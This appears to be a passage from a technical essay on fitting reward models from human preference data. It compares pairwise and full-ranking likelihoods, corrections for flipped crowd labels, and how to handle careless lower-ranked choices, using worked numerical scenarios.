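None of these studies compared pairs with full rankings on the same data, so they bear on the choice only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the lost efficiency matters. They found that the achievable gain in reward grows like the square root of either log M, where M is the number of comparisons, or the policy's allowed drift from its starting point, whichever is smaller. Using pairs from rankings of four is like losing 6% of the data. If M is 100,000, that lowers the gain by about 0.3%, or not at all if the allowed drift is the smaller quantity.

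How the policy treats poorly tested responses may matter more than the choice of objective. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for any number of comparisons, there are cases where always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward. A response that annotators rarely compared can get a high score by luck, and choosing the highest score favors such responses. With a penalty for uncertainty, both the pairwise objective and the full likelihood give near-optimal policies.

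The final comparison therefore has to use actual outputs. To limit the number of human judgments, the developer can start by letting both reward models choose among 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and asking people to judge only the cases where the choices differ. If the developer trains policies, they should compare the policies at equal drift, because reward models with different scales will move a policy different distances under the same penalty. The stopping point also affects the result. In one of Raychev and colleagues' comparisons, the policy trained with a fine-tuned judge peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was rated 542.

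### Careful rankings from six specialists

Suppose six medical specialists take their time and each rank four answers to 50 different questions, giving 300 complete rankings with no pairs dropped. This is about as favourable to the full likelihood as real data get.

The parameter of interest is the reward for citing evidence, on the scale used for the break-even table. Suppose the specialists' values for it have a standard deviation of 0.2. This adds 0.04/6 = 0.0067 to the variance of either estimate. Ranking noise adds 0.0056 for the pairs and 0.0052 for the full likelihood, so the full likelihood lowers the total variance by just under 3%. Twelve specialists ranking 25 questions each would lower the total variance by 27% with the same number of rankings.

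The break-even bias is 0.018. If the two fits differ by 0.01, the Hausman test shows no significant difference, but it would miss a bias of 0.036 about half the time. With only six clusters, the test's standard error is also rough, and leaving out one specialist at a time estimates it better than the formula does. The developer can reasonably use the full likelihood here, particularly if they need to predict which of four answers comes first.

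### Crowd-sourced pairs with flipped labels

Suppose 2,000 crowd workers each judge 20 pairs. The data contain no rankings, so the choice is between the ordinary pairwise loss and one that allows for flipped labels.

The way the data was collected or filtered may already have biased it. Some platforms might collect two labels per pair and deliver only the pairs on which the workers agree. If the workers are independent, this squares the odds that the recorded winner is the better response, so it doubles every reward gap. This filtering removes many flipped labels, but also genuine close calls.

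Suppose the developer instead receives all the labels, along with 500 answers from workers to test questions with obvious answers. Workers got 60 of the 500 wrong, which suggests a flip rate of 12%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 15%. The table shows what the fit converges to if the true flip rate is 12%.

| Assumed flip rate | True gap 2 | True gap 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| 9% | 1.76 | 2.44 |
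| 12% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 15% | 2.36 | 4.74 |

Overestimating the flip rate again does more harm than underestimating it, so 9% is a safer setting than 12%. The checked test pairs are essential for comparing the fits, because the uncorrected fit would score best on ordinary crowd labels. It predicts that the better response in the first column is chosen 79% of the time, exactly as in the noisy data. Careful judges would choose that response 88% of the time, and the fit that assumes 9% predicts 85%.

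If the developer only wants best-of-N sampling, the correction may not be worth the effort, because it mainly changes the size of the reward gaps between responses and seldom changes how the responses rank.

### Long rankings with careless lower places

Finally, suppose annotators rank eight responses, choosing the top three carefully and putting the other five in random order. The table compares three objectives when the true reward gaps are small. "Information" measures how well one ranking shows which rewards are higher, after correcting for any shrinkage of the gaps.

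| Objective | Gap recovered, careful throughout | Information | Gap recovered, lower five random | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce, all places | 100% | 0.75 | 49% | 0.18 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.67 | 64% | 0.28 |
| Plackett–Luce, top three places | 100% | 0.37 | 100% | 0.37 |

When annotators rank the lower places carelessly, the full likelihood goes from the best objective to the worst, because it gives those random choices more weight than the pairwise likelihood does. Both objectives are biased, and more data will not remove the bias. Dropping the lower places loses half the information if annotators were careful, but gives twice as much information as the full likelihood does if they were not.

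A Hausman test comparing estimates from the top three places and the full ranking has plenty of power, because these estimates share much less information than those from pairs and full rankings do. With 5,000 rankings and a true gap of 0.5, the top-three and full-ranking estimates would differ by 0.26, nearly eleven standard errors.

A difference between estimates from first choices and estimates from whole rankings doesn't prove that annotators were careless. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, calculated what happens when people rank three items with perfect consistency but their random errors are Gaussian. Relative to the third item, the true rewards are 2.22 and 1.11. Plackett–Luce gives 2.33 and 1.30 from first choices alone, and 1.97 and 0.95 from whole rankings. The estimates shrink when the lower ranks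 are included, just as they would with careless annotators.

The developer should drop the lower places if judges ranked them carelessly, but dropping them makes the estimates worse if the problem is that the model assumes the wrong error distribution. In the Gaussian example, the true gaps are equal, but the fit to first choices makes the second gap 28% larger than the first. Fitting all the pairs gives two equal gaps of 1.02, which is right apart from the scale. *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data* (Yan and Yoo, 2017) proves more generally that complete rankings allow an estimator based on pairs to recover the relative sizes of the coefficients under many error distributions, including some with correlated errors, as long as the better item of each pair wins more than half the time. An estimator that uses only first choices needs stronger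 assumptions.

New judgments can distinguish between the two explanations. The developer picks a few hundred pairs of responses from the lower places in the rankings, asks annotators to compare each pair on its own, and checks their answers against the original order. If that order was random, the answers will match it about half the time. The same would happen if the responses were nearly equal, so the developer should choose pairs for which a reward model fit to the top places predicts a clear gap.

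People may also grow careless gradually as they move down a ranking. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) describes several ways to handle this in families' rankings of schools and similar data. Researchers have dropped all choices below a certain place, let the noise grow from one place to the next, or fitted separate coefficients to early and late choices. The paper itself fits a separate model to each of the first few places. Separate coefficients let a developer see where the estimates begin to shrink, though it is best to choose the cutoff on one part of the data and fit the final model on another.
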